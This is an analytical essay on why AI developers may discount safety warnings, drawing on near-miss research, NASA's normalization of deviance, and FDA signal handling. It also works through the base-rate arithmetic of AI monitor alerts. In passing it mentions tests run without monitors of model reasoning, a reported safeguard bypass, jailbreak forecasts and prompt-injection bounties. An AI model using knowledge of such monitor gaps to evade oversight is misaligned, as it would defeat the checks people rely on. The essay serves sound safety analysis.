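A company can ignore a warning without misjudging the risk. Suppose a fault would cost it $100 million, and a delay that would certainly prevent this costs $10 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above 10%. If a competitor's launch raises the cost of delay to $50 million, the company should wait only if the chance is above 50%. It now demands much stronger proof, although neither the evidence nor the harm has changed. (This counts only the company's own losses. If much of the harm falls on other people, its standard of proof will be too high from the start.)

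The executives' reply is the most direct evidence for any of the seven explanations, because the people who made the decision gave the schedule as their reason. It doesn't establish what they believed about the risk, since they may have thought the monitoring was good enough. The employees' concern matched one of the causes OpenAI later named, that it had run the tests without its monitors of written reasoning. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, 杨 reports.

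Research on drug approvals provides only weak support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and critics suspect that it approves some unsafe drugs in its rush to meet them. In 2008, the agency acknowledged a "somewhat greater rate of withdrawals" among drugs approved just before a deadline, but argued that this could easily be chance. In *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, Doshi (2017) called on the agency to repeat the analysis with another decade of data. The pressure on an AI developer ought to be stronger than on the FDA, which doesn't sell the drugs it approves. But a developer sets its own launch dates, so it can move them more easily.

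### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were about as high after a near miss as after a success, but significantly different after a failure. In a second set of experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

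Some reassurance after a near miss is rational, but the near miss can still raise the estimated risk of a disaster by revealing a fault. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a certain fault, which would appear on every run. The fault is equally likely to be mild, causing a disaster on 1% of runs, or dangerous, causing one on 20%. The chance of a disaster on the next run is therefore about 1%. If the fault then appears without causing a disaster, that is slight evidence that it is mild, but the chance of a disaster on the next run rises to about 9.5% because the engineer now knows the fault exists. Ten more harmless runs would lower the chance to about 2.7%, which is still more than twice the original figure.

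The first near miss should alarm an engineer, and later ones should gradually provide some reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating this way, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. A developer could therefore keep the same estimate in its risk report while its staff took bigger chances.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and became more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, slightly overstates the case by calling it "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

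Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Madsen studied NASA's anomaly records from 1989 to 2010 and found, according to Design World, that the agency cataloged near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after foam debris struck it, launched at a time when NASA was reporting few near misses.

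The experiments probably apply best to individual decisions at a developer, such as whether to restart a test. They are less informative about a whole company, where a formal review may correct one person's mistaken sense of safety. OpenAI quickly resumed testing after July 5 but paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, as the near-miss explanation predicts. But the later attack was also more serious, and the leaders handling the earlier one lacked important information, so these differences could also explain the company's responses.

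### Normalization of deviance

Challenger's managers had seen many near misses before the fatal flight. Engineers had found damaged O-rings and added heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People accept a small departure from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and they measure the next departure against the one they already accepted.

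Vaughan's book, a historical study based on NASA's documents, contradicted the usual story that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overruled the engineers. According to a summary by Psych Safety, a site on workplace safety, she found that nobody broke rules or knowingly risked lives. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that anomalies occurred on many parts on every mission, so neither the O-ring damage nor the foam that later caused the loss of Columbia looked like a signal of danger until after the accidents.

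A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it can suggest what to look for at a developer. OpenAI accepted a predicted 40% rise in disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.6, which may well be reasonable for one release. Five such increases in a row would raise the rate from 0.05% of replies to about 0.27%, although no single step would look alarming. A fixed limit would prevent this drift, and OpenAI said the model met its safety bar. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence against normalization, because a comparison with the previous model helped stop the launch.

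The UK AI Security Institute is a better match because it kept allowing open internet access in its tests as models became more capable. The lack of harm from weaker models was limited evidence that stronger ones would be safe, just as successful warm-weather launches were limited evidence that Challenger could launch safely in the cold. Past results are even weaker evidence for AI, because developers replace their models every few months, while NASA flew much the same shuttle each time.

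David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and published an essay arguing that the company's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Expecting failures could make each one seem normal, as happened at NASA, but it could also make a company look harder for them.

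### Legal exposure

The legal incentive to fix a danger quietly could explain why developers rarely publish revised risk estimates, but it is a weaker explanation for why they act slowly.

The research is limited. The National Academies report notes that a fight over liability can obscure what contributed to an accident. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a study of drug warnings between 1997 and 2019, documents repercussions for 11 clinicians who had reported such reactions. People who see that happen may keep their concerns to themselves, whether or not anyone sues. Neither source measures whether a company avoids writing down what it believes.

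Evidence conflicts on whether legal exposure leads developers to discount warnings. Reuters' sources said that legal advisers had resisted a closer look at incidents like the wiki one, and OpenAI denied it. OpenAI's letter about Tumbler Ridge points the other way, because in it the company admitted that it would now refer an account it had earlier decided not to refer. Legal exposure is a plausible reason for silence, but there is little public evidence that it makes developers take warnings less seriously.

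### How drug regulators respond to warnings

Medicine has a longer record than AI of complaints about products already in use. The FDA collects reports of suspected side effects and looks for patterns that deserve investigation, which it calls potential signals. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in *BMJ*, followed all 603 potential signals that the agency published from its reporting system between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, taking no action on 91 (22%) and changing the drug's label for 319 (77%).

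The FDA had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old, but that doesn't reveal how long a typical decision took. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs whose risks were unknown when they went on sale:

| Drug | Reaction | US release | First FDA advisory | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin | Severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
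| Varenicline | Suicidal behavior | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |
| Exenatide | Pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |

The agency issued its first public advisory 20 to 30 months after release, and the labels changed two to five months after that.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* measures the time from the first published report of a reaction to a new warning. Of 13 new warnings, six came in the same year as the report and four came the following year. The first reports appeared a median of 7.5 years after approval. These reactions were unusually serious, so the response to an ordinary one may well be slower.

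The same pattern appeared when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. Anthropic took most of a month to start investigating the complaints, then began fixing the bugs within days. The time it takes to change a drug label doesn't carry over to AI, because a developer can reverse a setting overnight, while a label change involves both a manufacturer and a regulator. But a drug stays the same for decades while evidence about it accumulates. If a developer took three years to resolve a complaint, it would probably have replaced the model several times.

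### When discounting is right

Most alerts about a rare behavior are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose a behavior occurs in 10 of a million conversations, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is true. An employee who assumes that any given alert is false will almost always be correct.

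If staff spend two minutes on each alert, finding nine cases will take more than 330 hours. That effort is worthwhile for attempted break-ins but not for overly flattering replies. Counting the alerts without reading them wouldn't help much. If the behavior became three times as common, the total would rise from about 10,009 to 10,027, and chance alone could easily move it by 100.

A second, independent check would help a great deal. If another monitor with the same error rates examined only the flagged conversations, about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so roughly one in 13 would be real. A third independent monitor would leave about 7 true alerts and one false one. In practice, monitors tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's murder scene, so the gain would be smaller.

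European drug regulators seem to reason in a similar way. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, studied 172 signals that a European Medicines Agency committee had assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee updated the product information for 101 and closed 71 without action. It updated the information for 18 of the 20 signals with evidence from at least three types of source, such as case reports, clinical studies and animal tests. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an update were 7.8 times as high for these signals, but there were so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 40. The committee was also more likely to act if there was a plausible mechanism (73% of signals compared with 39%), the event was serious, or the drug was no more than five years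 old.

These are sensible reasons to take one warning more seriously than another, and most would also make sense for an AI developer. But Insani and colleagues could predict only what the committee decided, not whether its decisions were right.

Developers have other good reasons to discount complaints. People who complain aren't a random sample of users, and they may want something harmful. After OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating in August 2025, some users asked for the old warmth back. Developers also can't reproduce some reports. When Anthropic checked a claimed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, it concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs.

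Failing to reproduce a reported fault is strong evidence against the report only if the attempt would probably have reproduced a real fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a complaint is right. If its staff would reproduce a real fault 90% of the time and they fail, the chance drops to 9%. If they would succeed only 30% of the time, it drops to 41%. Anthropic was closer to the second situation in early 2026, when its staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public and initially couldn't reproduce faults that were real.

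### How to tell good discounting from bad

One ignored warning that came true is weak evidence that a company discounts warnings too much. The Times reported the two employees' emails because a break-in followed, and newspapers don't usually report ignored warnings that came to nothing. To judge whether a developer discounts too much, an outsider would need to know how many reports it had dismissed, why, and how many later proved right.

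A developer could estimate how many of the reports it dismissed were real, without waiting for disasters, by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. If it checked 200 out of 10,000 and none was real, it could be about 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the total were. That could still be as many as 150 real reports, so it would need a larger sample if even a few of them could be catastrophic.

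Setting thresholds before the reports arrive would also help. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had applied its rule and argue about whether the rule was any good.

Drug regulation again provides a partial model. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals it is evaluating, warns that a listing doesn't mean the drug has the risk, and later adds what it decided. The list for late 2023 includes a possible link between acetaminophen and metabolic acidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the body, which the FDA was still evaluating in March 2026. Anyone can see that the evaluation has taken more than two years. The list omits reports that never became signals, so it isn't a complete record of what the agency dismissed.

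None of the developers in the cases above has published anything comparable. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) describes the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 with its framework for reporting misalignment, but the company had already accepted these incidents as worth reporting. Anthropic came closest on later outcomes when it compared its forecast about universal jailbreaks with what had happened. OpenAI has published some thresholds in advance, such as its rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for a bounty. But neither company has published a rate of complaints or everyday misbehavior that would stop a launch.

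A public log showing the dates of each report and of the developer's first response would also settle some simple disputes. For example, independent researchers told the Times that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. OpenAI says it acts promptly on the vulnerabilities researchers submit.
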